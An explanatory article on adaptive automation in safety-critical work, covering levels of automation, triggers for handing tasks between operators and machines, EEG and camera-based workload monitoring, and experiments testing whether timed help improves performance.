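# Adaptive automation in safety-critical work: monitoring operators, influencing them and taking over life-and-death tasks

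## What is adaptive automation?

Adaptive automation changes which tasks a machine does and which a person does while the work is under way. The person, called the operator, runs or supervises the system and may be a pilot, a driver, an air traffic controller or a weapons officer. Each change is triggered by an event, a measurement or a prediction. For example, a system may take on more of the flying when it estimates that a pilot has too much to do, and give some back when the pilot has too little. The research began in aviation and has since spread to process plants, cars and the supervision of military robots.

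Designers want adaptive automation mainly to regulate mental workload, the demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity at that moment. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) point out that the same demands can leave a superior pilot with capacity to spare and push an average one to the limit. Too little work is also a hazard. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that boredom and monotony cause stress and poorer performance.

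### Static, adaptable and adaptive automation

In the cockpit, either the pilot or the machine can handle vertical navigation (climbing, descending and holding an altitude). Under static automation, the designers decide in advance which of them does it for the whole flight. Under adaptable automation, the pilot decides, and might hand the task to the machine in the cruise and take it back for the descent. Under adaptive automation, the system itself reassigns the task, taking it over when it estimates that the pilot is overloaded and returning it when the workload falls.

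Strictly static allocation is rare in flight. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, considers lateral and vertical navigation. If control could never shift, a designer would have four options: the pilot always does both tasks, the machine always does both, or they split the tasks permanently in one of two ways. None is practical, because pilots usually do both tasks at takeoff, may hand over vertical navigation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise and may take one back during the descent. Static allocation makes sense where a person cannot do the task at all, as in experimental aircraft that are unstable by design and need corrections second by second.

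Specialists disagree on how to classify the ordinary autopilot. Vogl and colleagues call it static automation because it works at a set level until the pilot intervenes. *What to Automate* (2013) gives it as an example of adaptable automation because the pilot can adjust the level at any time. The second usage is more helpful because it shows who changes the level.

An adaptive system needs a rule about workload or safety that governs when work shifts between people and machine. Inagaki gives an example of a shift without such a rule. Two pilots have set up an automatic landing when the controller, because of strong winds, sends them to another runway that lacks the equipment for it. They disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time. Work has shifted from the machine to the pilots at the worst moment, but this is not adaptive automation, because workload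 and safety rules played no part in the change.

Control can also move by degrees. When operator and machine share control, they work on one function together, as when a lane-keeping system adds force to the driver's steering. When they trade control, they take turns performing the whole function. In a machine-initiated takeover, the machine takes control without an order from the operator. A handback is the return of control to the operator.

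### The problem with fixed automation

The case for adaptive automation rests largely on how fixed automation affects the people who remain. The classic account of these effects is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which takes most of its examples from industrial process plants. By an irony, Bainbridge meant an outcome directly opposite to the expected one. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) interpret her term as a solution that makes the problem bigger, and use it to criticise their own discipline's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

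Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice are watching the machine and stepping in when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions as it makes them "an impossible task", because the plant's owners installed the computer to decide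 faster and weigh more factors than a person can.

Stepping in is no easier. (Bainbridge calls this "take-over", but here the operator takes over from the machine, the reverse of a machine-initiated takeover.) The operator needs practised skill, which fades with disuse, and a current picture of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but an emergency leaves no time for this. The picture is now usually called situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who has lost awareness or skill because the machine was doing the task is said to be "out of the loop".

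Adaptive automation is meant to avoid this problem. If the machine helps only when the operator needs help, the operator does the task the rest of the time and stays practised and aware. Bainbridge was cautious about the early experiments. In one cockpit simulator study, an autopilot improved overall control in a complex task but manual control did better in a simple one, which suggested that the computer should help only when workload is high. But another researcher had observed that people let the computer assign the work when workload was light and overrode it much more often when workload was heavy, which was when it was supposed to be useful. Bainbridge also stressed that operators must know which tasks the computer has at any moment, or they will be as confused as a human team that hasn't settled who does what.

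### Levels and stages

Automation is a matter of degree and is usually measured on a ten-step scale. The scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. The table follows the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces and adds the operator's position.

| Level | What the computer does | Where the operator stands |
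|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in a limited time | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | No say before the act |
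| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | No say before the act |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the operator | No say before the act |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Plays no part |

A machine with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, whereas one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Inagaki places the boundary of human final authority between levels 5 and 6. At level 6 silence counts as consent, so the operator's authority is limited by the time allowed for a veto. Level numbers depend on the scale. A different ten-level scale, published for aircraft in 1988, puts the operator's consent at level 6.

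A single number also doesn't show which part of a job the machine is doing. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Inagaki gives cockpit examples. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the aircraft's systems may hold back the fire bell until about 400 feet to avoid distracting the pilots, which automates information gathering. A ground-proximity system automates analysis when it compares the aircraft's position with a terrain database and colours the map red, amber and green. The collision-avoidance system that calls out "climb, climb, climb" automates a decision, at level 4, since pilots may disregard it if they are sure it is wrong. It can't move the aircraft, so the pilots must act themselves.

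Leaving the action to people also has risks. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted at once to a ground warning but forgot to retract the speed brakes, and the plane crashed. Inagaki judged that automatic retraction of the brakes at full thrust could have prevented the crash.

Experiments support the distinction between stages. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulated battle in which participants matched friendly units to enemy targets. Some had an aid that only laid out the relevant information, while others had one that ranked or recommended choices. Correct recommendations helped more than information alone and saved time. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply among people given recommendations but held up among those given only information. The drop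 was larger with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time than with one that was right 60 percent, presumably because people had more reason to trust the more reliable aid. The paper therefore recommends automating information gathering and analysis heavily, if necessary, but keeping the automation of high-risk decisions at a moderate level, where a person makes the final choice.

### Triggers

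An adaptive system needs rules for when to hand a particular task to the machine and when to hand it back to the operator. These rules differ mainly in what triggers the handover.

Critical events are the simplest trigger. A military aircraft might switch on all its defences when the pilot begins a "pop-up" weapon delivery, a short, predictable burst of heavy work. Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne combat system, works similarly. As Parasuraman and colleagues describe it, the ship's commander sets a few rules beforehand, and the system has three modes. In manual mode the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode the system prepares a missile when a set event occurs, such as an enemy aircraft reaching a given range, but the operator presses the fire button. In fully automatic mode the ship's defences act without the operator, because there is too little time for the operator to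 react. The rules are kept few so that the people who set them can foresee the consequences. The weakness of such rules is that they don't depend on how well the operator is coping.

A second kind of trigger is the operator's own performance. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Barnes, Cosenzo and their colleagues, people supervised simulated air and ground robots while symbols on a map occasionally changed. If someone noticed fewer than half of the changes, the software began identifying targets for them. This kind of trigger responds to the individual, but performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to measure, so the help comes after the trouble has started.

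Physiological signals may be quicker, and they can still be measured when an operator is thinking hard but not touching anything. For example, a classifier trained on a person's brain, heart and eye signals might call for help when it detects overload. Operator state monitoring means estimating workload, attention, fatigue or consciousness from the body or from behaviour.

The remaining kind of trigger is a predictive model, which estimates in advance when an operator will struggle. If it forecasts overload at a certain minute of a mission, the automation comes on then. A basic model treats all operators alike, so it gives the same help to those who are coping. Designers can also combine triggers, using an event to narrow down when an operator might need help and a measurement to confirm that they do.

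Whatever the trigger, the system must not switch control too readily. In one laboratory study that Inagaki reviews, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance.

### From the 1970s to the present

Before adaptive automation, designers divided work by listing what people and machines each do better. The best-known list, which Paul Fitts edited in 1951, gave judgement and improvisation to people, and speed, force and repetition to machines. William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, grew frustrated with such lists in 1974, during an Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. His team kept finding situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Often either could have done the task acceptably, so there seemed little reason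 to assign it permanently to one. *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations* (Rouse, 1975) compared static with dynamic allocation of responsibility.

The following year his group's *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) described a simulated cockpit built for NASA research. The subject flew a mapped route with a joystick, watched dials for failing subsystems and worked through a checklist on a keypad for each failure. The group treated pilot and computer as two servers sharing one queue of tasks, with the computer "a copilot of sorts". In a later experiment by Chu and Rouse, the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting in the queue and the pilot was flying by hand, or when three were waiting and the autopilot was flying.

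Rouse recalled that pilots' comments on adaptive automation in 1974 and 1975 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", though by 1987 he found them positive, if still conservative. In the meantime, according to Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, other researchers had proposed using physiological signals to redistribute tasks, and the US Navy had begun to fund experiments. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that design advice still came mostly from "armchair" analysis, and that nobody had reliably demonstrated the approach in a laboratory, simulator or cockpit. Later in the decade the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an adaptive aid for US Army helicopter crews, passed flight tests.

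Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 articles selected from a decade of research and concluded that adaptive automation could improve performance, depending on context and design. Vogl and colleagues observe that current aircraft often rely on automation that pilots select manually. They treat automation that responds to a pilot's sensed state as a goal for future aircraft.

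### Who makes the change

Rouse argued for letting the machine decide when to change the level of automation. An operator who most needs help has the least attention left for requesting and supervising it, and one who could easily do both could probably manage the task alone. The opposing principle, human-centred automation, reserves every such decision for the operator, on the grounds that people cannot work well with a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a trade-off in which changes made by the system are less predictable, while changes made by the operator add to the operator's workload. For military systems, they suggest starting with automation that asks permission or announces what it will do unless overridden, and allowing specific actions without permission where the crew's safety is at stake.

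This design raises three questions. What may the machine measure about the operator to decide when to help? How may it influence the operator through its choice of what to display, emphasise or hold back? And what may it do without permission when the task is flying the aircraft or firing the weapon?

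## How does a machine measure an operator's mental state?

An adaptive system estimates mental workload from something that tends to change with it, such as voltages on the scalp or movements of the eyelids, because no instrument measures workload directly. Software converts the recording into a number, and when that number crosses a threshold, the system changes the division of work between operator and machine. Designers choose what to record, how to convert it and where to set the threshold, and these choices all affect how often the system intervenes at the wrong time.

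Much of the aviation research uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the electrical activity of large groups of brain cells through electrodes on the scalp. The signal mixes faster and slower waves. Software separates them into frequency bands and calculates the power, or strength, of each. In *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the usual definitions. Theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) increase with drowsiness. Alpha waves (8 to 12) are strongest in relaxed wakefulness, especially with the eyes closed. Beta waves (12 to 30) accompany alertness and active thinking. Other laboratories draw the boundaries slightly differently.

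### The NASA engagement index

A formula from NASA's Langley Research Center combines these bands in one number. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, measured engagement as:

beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

The ratio rises as a person becomes more alert. In an invented example, a beta power of 6, an alpha power of 8 and a theta power of 4 give a ratio of 6 / (8 + 4), or 0.5. If alpha then falls to 4 and theta to 2 while beta stays the same, the ratio doubles to 1.

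The NASA group compared several candidate formulas by letting each one control which simulated flight tasks were automated. Under negative feedback, the system gave the person more manual work when the index fell and automated a task when it rose. Under positive feedback, it did the reverse. If an index tracks how much a task engages someone, negative feedback should keep it within a narrow range, as a thermostat does with temperature, and positive feedback should produce longer, more erratic swings. The beta ratio separated the two conditions best. This is good evidence that the index responds to a switch between manual and automatic work, but it doesn't establish what index value indicates that a person has too much to do.

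The first version of the system also had a flaw, which Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) describe in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*. The system switched tasks according to whether the index had risen or fallen since the last measurement. If a drowsy operator became slightly less drowsy, it could automate a task even though the operator was still far below their normal level. A later version recorded each person's average index beforehand and compared new readings with that baseline.

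A high reading is still ambiguous. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* reports that researchers have used the same index to detect vigilance, engagement and mental workload. In one experiment in real aircraft, difficult flying raised the index, and pilots missed more of the sounds they were supposed to notice. An adaptive system would help such a pilot if its designer took a high value to mean overload, but not if the designer took it to mean healthy engagement. *EEG-Based Engagement Monitoring in Cognitive Games* found that the most widely used EEG engagement index did not perform best, possibly because beta activity varies between brain regions.

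### From scalp to trigger in air traffic control

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, connected a workload estimate to a realistic air traffic control simulator in Toulouse. Their 12 participants were student controllers, about 23 years old, finishing three years of training. Each wore nine electrodes, six over the front of the head and three over the parietal region, towards the back.

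Blinks produce slow voltages that overlap with theta waves, so the software used the electrode in the middle of the forehead to estimate each blink's effect and subtract it from the other electrodes' signals. It then cut the signal into two-second windows, starting a new one every eighth of a second. Controllers talk and move as they work, which also contaminates the signal, so the software discarded any window with very large or abrupt voltage changes.

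Next came calibration. Each student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. For every window, the software calculated the power of theta waves at the front of the head and alpha waves at the parietal electrodes, with the limits of the bands adjusted to the person's own alpha rhythm. A statistical procedure kept the measurements that best separated easy from hard traffic and gave each a weight. From then on, the software could score any new window with a weighted sum:

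score = (weight 1 × power 1) + (weight 2 × power 2) + … + constant

Each "power" is the strength of the signal in a narrow range of frequencies within one band at one electrode. Single scores fluctuate, so the system averaged them over 30 seconds. The team chose this period with controllers and human-factors specialists as a compromise between a steady estimate and a quick response. A sudden overload still takes time to raise the average.

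Finally, the software set a threshold for each student. It tried possible thresholds on the calibration data and kept the one that came closest to flagging every hard window and no easy ones. On average, it classified 75 percent of the calibration windows correctly, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between students. This accuracy was calculated from scores before the 30-second smoothing, which probably made the live estimate more reliable.

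Theta has opposite meanings in the two systems. In the NASA index, more theta means less engagement, whereas Aricò and colleagues chose frontal theta because earlier studies found that it rises with workload. Other evidence also conflicts. Prinzel and colleagues cite experiments in which theta fell as tasks became harder. A survey of pilot research in *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft and EEG* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes one simulator study in which theta rose under high load and another, with eight Army helicopter pilots, in which frontal theta fell. The scalp location and the type of task may explain some of these differences. Calibrating the weights for each person avoids assuming one rule for everyone, but ties the estimate to the tasks used in calibration.

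When a student's score passed the threshold in the Toulouse simulator, the radar display changed in four ways:

- It showed only critical alarms.
- It removed aircraft that were not in the controller's sector and would not cross it.
- It put a blue background behind the label of an aircraft that was calling on the radio, until the controller moved the mouse over it.
- It marked a collision warning with a shrinking animated box instead of a blinking colour.

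The machine did not direct any traffic. It changed only what the controller saw.

Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive display available and one without, in random order. Each scenario began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. The display adapted more often in the hard period than in the easy one (p = 0.04), as intended. Students also completed actions such as handing an aircraft to the next sector faster when adaptation was available (p = 0.045). They reported somewhat lower workload on a questionnaire, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The questionnaire covered the whole scenario, including the easy part, when the display was supposed to do little, so it could have missed a benefit limited to the hard part.

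The EEG score in the hard period was also lower with adaptation than without it (p = 0.04). This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the team used the same score to trigger the help and to measure its success. They ran seven significance tests on 12 people, and the favourable results all had p-values between 0.03 and 0.045, close to the usual limit of 0.05. The experiment also had no condition in which the new display stayed on throughout, so the students may have been faster because the display was better, whether or not the EEG switched it on at the right moments.

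### Rare overload and false triggers

If overload is rare, as it may be in ordinary work, most triggers can be false even at an accuracy of 75 percent. Three out of four triggers would be correct only if the operator were overloaded about half the time, as in a calibration with equal amounts of easy and hard traffic.

Suppose an operator is overloaded 5 percent of the time, and a detector has a sensitivity of 75 percent (it flags 75 percent of overloaded moments) and a specificity of 75 percent (it leaves 75 percent of the others unflagged). Out of 10,000 moments, 500 are overloaded, and the detector flags 375 of them. It also wrongly flags 25 percent of the other 9,500, or 2,375. Only 375 of its 2,750 flags, or about 14 percent, are correct.

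Raising the threshold reduces false triggers but makes the system miss more real overloads. The next table extends the example, on the assumption that scores for overloaded and normal moments follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overloaded moments missed | False triggers | Correct share of triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91% | 50% | 45 | 4,750 | 9% |
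| Middle | 75% | 75% | 125 | 2,375 | 14% |
| High | 53% | 90% | 235 | 950 | 22% |
| Very high | 16% | 99% | 420 | 95 | 46% |

Even the strictest setting gives more false triggers than correct ones, and it misses 84 percent of the overloaded moments. The right threshold depends on what the system does when triggered. A false trigger may do little harm if the system only removes distant aircraft from a screen, but it may be dangerous if the system takes over the controls. Failing to take over may also be dangerous when the operator is unconscious.

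More of the system's triggers are correct when it combines the estimate with an event. If it acted on the estimate only during busy approaches, and operators were overloaded 30 percent of that time, the same 75 percent detector would be right in about 56 percent of its triggers. A better sensor also helps, but its specificity has to be very high when the state it detects is rare.

### Cameras in cars

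Electrode caps are impractical for everyday driving, so driver monitoring systems commonly use a camera. It sits on the steering column or dashboard, or near the mirror, and films the driver's face in near-infrared light, which is invisible to the driver and works at night. Software finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, then fits them to a three-dimensional model of a head to calculate which way the driver is facing.

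The direction of the eyes needs a finer measurement. The infrared lamp makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves more than the reflection does, so the distance between the two indicates where the driver is looking. The software assigns each glance to a zone, such as the road, a mirror or the central screen, and times how long the eyes are away from the road.

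To measure drowsiness, the camera tracks the eyelids. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time that the lids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. The software has to calculate it over a period, often a minute or more, to tell slow, drooping lids from ordinary blinks. As with the smoothed EEG score, a longer period makes the measure steadier but slower to show a change.

A camera can't always see a driver's eyes clearly. Sunglasses may block infrared light, ordinary glasses may add reflections, and low sun, a hat or a hand on the wheel can obscure part of the face. If the system can't track the eyes, it may fall back on head direction. It can then miss a driver who glances down at a phone without moving their head, or flag one who turns their head slightly while still watching the road. The system can also mistake narrow eyes, or eyes squinting into the sun, for drowsy ones.

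Even a camera that works perfectly can miss inattention, because people do not always notice what they look at. A driver can face the road while thinking about something else, or look straight at a cyclist without registering the danger. Pupils tend to widen when people think hard, so their size gives some indication of mental effort, but they also respond strongly to light, which changes constantly in a moving car.

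A system can estimate a driver's state without watching the face. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, list one earlier system that inferred workload from steering and braking on real roads. Their own method uses what drivers report and whether they are using the automation. Twenty people drove a simulator and rated their trust, workload and perceived risk from 0 to 100 when they stopped at certain junctions. The researchers fitted a separate model to each driver and calculated a range of possible states at each moment instead of a single value. The method was more accurate than a standard probabilistic one at predicting whether the driver would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later. A range also allows a cautious designer to delay a change until all the plausible values support it. But the method needs drivers to answer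 questions, which they can't do in an emergency.

### What counts as high workload?

Software needs labeled examples of high and low workload to learn from, whichever sensor it uses, and no independent measure can establish which examples are labeled correctly. Prinzel and colleagues note that specialists disagree even on how to define workload. Some psychologists define it by the demands on perception and thought, while engineers tend to prefer definitions based on how tasks queue up or on control theory. Specialists increasingly agree that workload has several dimensions, which no single measurement can capture.

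Researchers often label the data by the difficulty of the task. Everything recorded during heavy traffic counts as high workload, even if the controller is coping easily or has a quiet spell. Questionnaires record the operator's own experience. The most common one, the NASA Task Load Index, asks about mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. People usually complete it after the task, so one rating has to cover many minutes. The remaining option is to measure performance, but it can stay normal while the operator works increasingly hard to maintain it.

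These measures can diverge. The P300, a well-studied brain signal, is a brief wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds or more after a surprising or relevant event. Researchers play occasional tones during a task and expect the wave to shrink when the task leaves less attention for the tones. In one flight simulation that Prinzel and colleagues review, the wave shrank as flying became harder. In another, turbulence and a shortage of oxygen clearly worsened the pilots' flying, but the response to the tones followed no consistent pattern, so a system that relied on the P300 might have missed the problem.

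Situation awareness is easier to check because questions about the situation have right answers. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025), 31 people ran simulated cockpit tasks for 24 minutes. The researchers paused the simulation 12 times, blanked the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time. Some tested perception (is this pump on?), some comprehension (is the fuel level in this tank rising?) and some projection (will the tank fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds?). The participants wore six types of sensor. Two recorded brain activity, and the other four recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements.

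The team measured success with Q², the share of the variation in scores that a model predicts in data it has not seen. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average every time. Q² was 0.36 for the total score, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. The models could use the sensor data to predict overall awareness to some extent, but they could not usefully predict whether someone understood what was happening. This matters for adaptive automation because an operator may see every instrument and still misjudge what the machine is doing. Participants also had to be able to read the screen without glasses, which carmakers cannot require of drivers.

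### New people, new days and real aircraft

Current methods can lose much of their accuracy when applied to people whose data they were not trained on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGIB-Workload*, recorded eight air traffic controllers at five levels of workload, from rest to emergency handling. The software identified the right level 82 percent of the time when it was trained and tested on the same controller. For controllers whose data it had not seen, accuracy fell to 29 percent, which was better than the 12 other methods in the comparison but not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing. On two larger public datasets, which distinguish only rest from a demanding task, accuracy on new people was 81 and 75 percent.

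The drop has a biological explanation. Connections between brain regions differ so much between people that two recordings of one person doing different tasks often resemble each other more than recordings of two people doing the same task. Software can therefore easily learn to identify the person instead of their mental workload. A model trained on a narrow group may also give wrong readings for people outside it, including neurodivergent operators.

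*DMG-GCN* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its model classified three levels of workload in 21 air traffic management students and was right 80.3 percent of the time on people it had not trained on, against 33 percent for guessing. But the levels differed in content as well as difficulty. At the low level, students could read key information on the screen. At the medium level they had to remember it from speech alone, and at the high level they also handled conflicts between aircraft and did mental arithmetic. The model may therefore have partly recognised reading, listening or arithmetic rather than workload itself. Consistent with this, the network it associated with the medium level centred on the right temporal region, which helps process sound. The students also kept their hands in a fixed position to reduce interference from muscles, whereas working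 controllers move freely.

High accuracy can also result from the design of the test. In *Air Traffic Controller Workload Detection Based on EEG Signals*, Shao, Li and Sun (2024) recorded experienced controllers in a series of half-hour scenes. They tried several scene orders in a preliminary experiment and chose the one in which the EEG differed most between scenes. They then split the data at random into training and test sets, so the software could be tested on the same people and sessions it had trained on. Brain signals change over several hours as people tire and electrodes settle, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising when a recording was made. Controllers also rested with their eyes closed, which by itself strengthens alpha waves, so telling rest from work partly meant telling closed eyes from open ones.

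Signals may also drift from one session to the next. *Mental workload assessment by monitoring brain, heart, and eye* reports that theta activity changed between sessions in tests of working memory, attention shifting and situation awareness. Practice could account for some of the change, but a threshold set in one session may still be wrong in another. Aricò's team avoided the problem by calibrating each student just before the test. To do the same, an airline would need every pilot to complete easy and hard exercises before a flight, and these could hardly include a realistic emergency.

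Most of the studies of pilots that Yuan and colleagues survey took place in simulators, and many report accuracies between about 75 and 95 percent. In aircraft, engine vibration, electrical interference and muscle activity add noise to the recordings. Dry electrodes are also more practical there because they need no gel, but they pick up a noisier signal. In *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* (2025), Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues analysed recordings from 22 pilots who wore six dry electrodes in a light aircraft. After excluding five pilots because of data problems, they distinguished low from high workload with an average accuracy of 84.6 percent, compared with about 70 percent in an earlier analysis of the same experiment.

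Accuracy varied widely between pilots. With the chosen settings, it was 97 percent for one pilot and 60 percent for another, when guessing would give 50 percent. The two conditions also differed in more than workload, because every pilot first watched an instructor fly a circuit of the airfield and then flew the second one. The pilots rated the second circuit as much more demanding, but it also required them to move the controls. The classifier may have detected the movement or the passage of time as well as the mental effort.

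## Does adaptive automation improve performance?

A rough estimate of workload is still useful if it times help better than a fixed schedule would. People who use adaptive automation usually do somewhat better than people who work by hand or with fixed automation. But an adaptive system also changes how much help people get and how often tasks switch between person and machine, and either could explain the improvement. Few experiments separate these effects from the effect of timing, and their results conflict.

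### Stabilising and destabilising feedback

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and Old Dominion University in Virginia ran a long series of experiments that used the EEG engagement index to switch a tracking task between person and machine. In this task, the participant uses a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a cross on a screen. Freeman (1995) reported on an early version to NASA. *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2000) describes three more experiments, the first of which compared electrode sites. In *A Closed-Loop System for Examining Psychophysiological Measures for Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues, 2000), participants did either one task or three.

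Several of these experiments compared negative feedback, which steadies engagement, with positive feedback, which destabilizes it. People tracked better under negative feedback. But Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* that positive feedback is designed to drive engagement to extremes. The difference could therefore come entirely from positive feedback making performance worse.

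Comparing the system with unaided work avoids this problem. Bailey and colleagues report that in the experiments from 2000, adaptive automation improved tracking by about 15 percent over fully manual control. However, the adaptive system did part of the tracking, so the rest it gave people may have helped them regardless of when it came.

Simple schedules that don't measure the operator can help too. Prinzel and colleagues cite an experiment in which six pilots tracked better when the task switched between pilot and automation every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60. Inagaki, apparently describing the same experiment, concluded instead that very short cycles disrupt performance. In a similar experiment with nine people, the 15-second cycle also gave the best tracking, but participants rated their workload higher.

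### The same help at someone else's moments

To isolate the effect of timing, researchers give a second group the same help at moments unrelated to that group's own state. In a "yoked" design, each person in the second group gets the automation schedule of a partner in the adaptive group. If the system takes over one participant's tracking task at 1:10 and returns it at 1:25 in response to their EEG, the partner's task switches at the same times, whatever the partner's own EEG shows. Both have the same amount of automation and the same number of interruptions. Researchers can also give the help at random times.

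Prinzel and colleagues used both methods in their 2001 experiment with 36 students. For 12 students, their own EEG switched the tracking task between manual and automatic. Another 12 got copies of those students' switching schedules, and the last 12 had a similar number of switches at random times. Everyone also counted high tones among low ones. Each student did one 16-minute session based on negative feedback and one based on positive feedback. Time spent tracking by hand did not differ significantly between the two, so negative feedback did not simply give students more rest.

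The adaptive group's tracking error was about 23 percent lower than the yoked group's. Most of the benefit came in the negative-feedback session, when the adaptive group tracked better and reported less workload than any group in either session. The adaptive group's P300 brain response to the tones was also twice as large as the yoked group's, which suggests that the adaptive group had more attention to spare. The random group did about as well as the yoked group, so the yoked schedules were probably not unusually disruptive.

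Bailey and colleagues repeated the yoked comparison with harder work. Their students had to track the circle, keep two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, watch for failures in an automated system, and remember readings from surrounding gauges. The team excluded four of the 40 participants because they could not do the tasks adequately. The adaptive and yoked groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, failure detection or workload.

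In a second experiment with another 40 students, participants could press the spacebar to automate the tracking for 10 seconds. Their yoked partners received the same help without asking for it. The table gives group averages from both papers. Lower is better in every row, but error scales differ between tasks and papers.

| Experiment | Measure | Help timed for this person | Same help, yoked | Significant difference? |
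|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prinzel and colleagues, EEG trigger | Tracking error | 8.6 | 11.1 | Yes |
| | Workload rating | 63.7 | 88.0 | Yes |
| Bailey and colleagues, EEG trigger | Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | No |
| | Fuel management error | 159.8 | 146.3 | No |
| | Workload rating | 58.6 | 63.3 | No |
| Bailey and colleagues, spacebar | Tracking error | 33.6 | 27.2 | No |
| | Fuel management error | 182.8 | 127.7 | Yes |
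| | Workload rating | 73.5 | 60.5 | Yes |

The two EEG experiments used the same index but differed in other ways. Prinzel's team measured each person's baseline at rest, whereas Bailey's measured it during 20 minutes of practice. Bailey's participants also had two demanding manual tasks, so automating one of them may have mattered less. Chance could also explain the different results. Experiments with 12 or 18 people per group can reliably detect only differences of roughly one standard deviation or more, so they can easily miss a moderate benefit and are likely to overestimate any benefit they find.

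Bailey and colleagues did find one advantage for the EEG trigger. Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire on how readily they become complacent about automation. Among those with high scores, the yoked participants remembered the gauges poorly, while those with the EEG trigger did about as well as people with lower scores. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but it needs replication because it concerns a subgroup in an experiment with several outcome measures.

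Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2007) used the random method in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*. Software trained on physiological signals detected when people controlling simulated drones were overloaded and then gave them help. The operators performed better with this help than with no help or with help at random times. This is good evidence that timing matters, because random help would have worked equally well if the operators had only needed more automation. The gain was larger when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered help separately for each person instead of using a group average.

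### More automation, or less

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004), participants did a dynamic control task together with a secondary monitoring task. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a review discussed below, reports that performance on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation, while adaptive periods of automation improved the monitoring. Johnson suggests that the automation freed people at opportune moments. A simpler explanation is that people had more attention for monitoring because they had less to do on the main task, so the improvement is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

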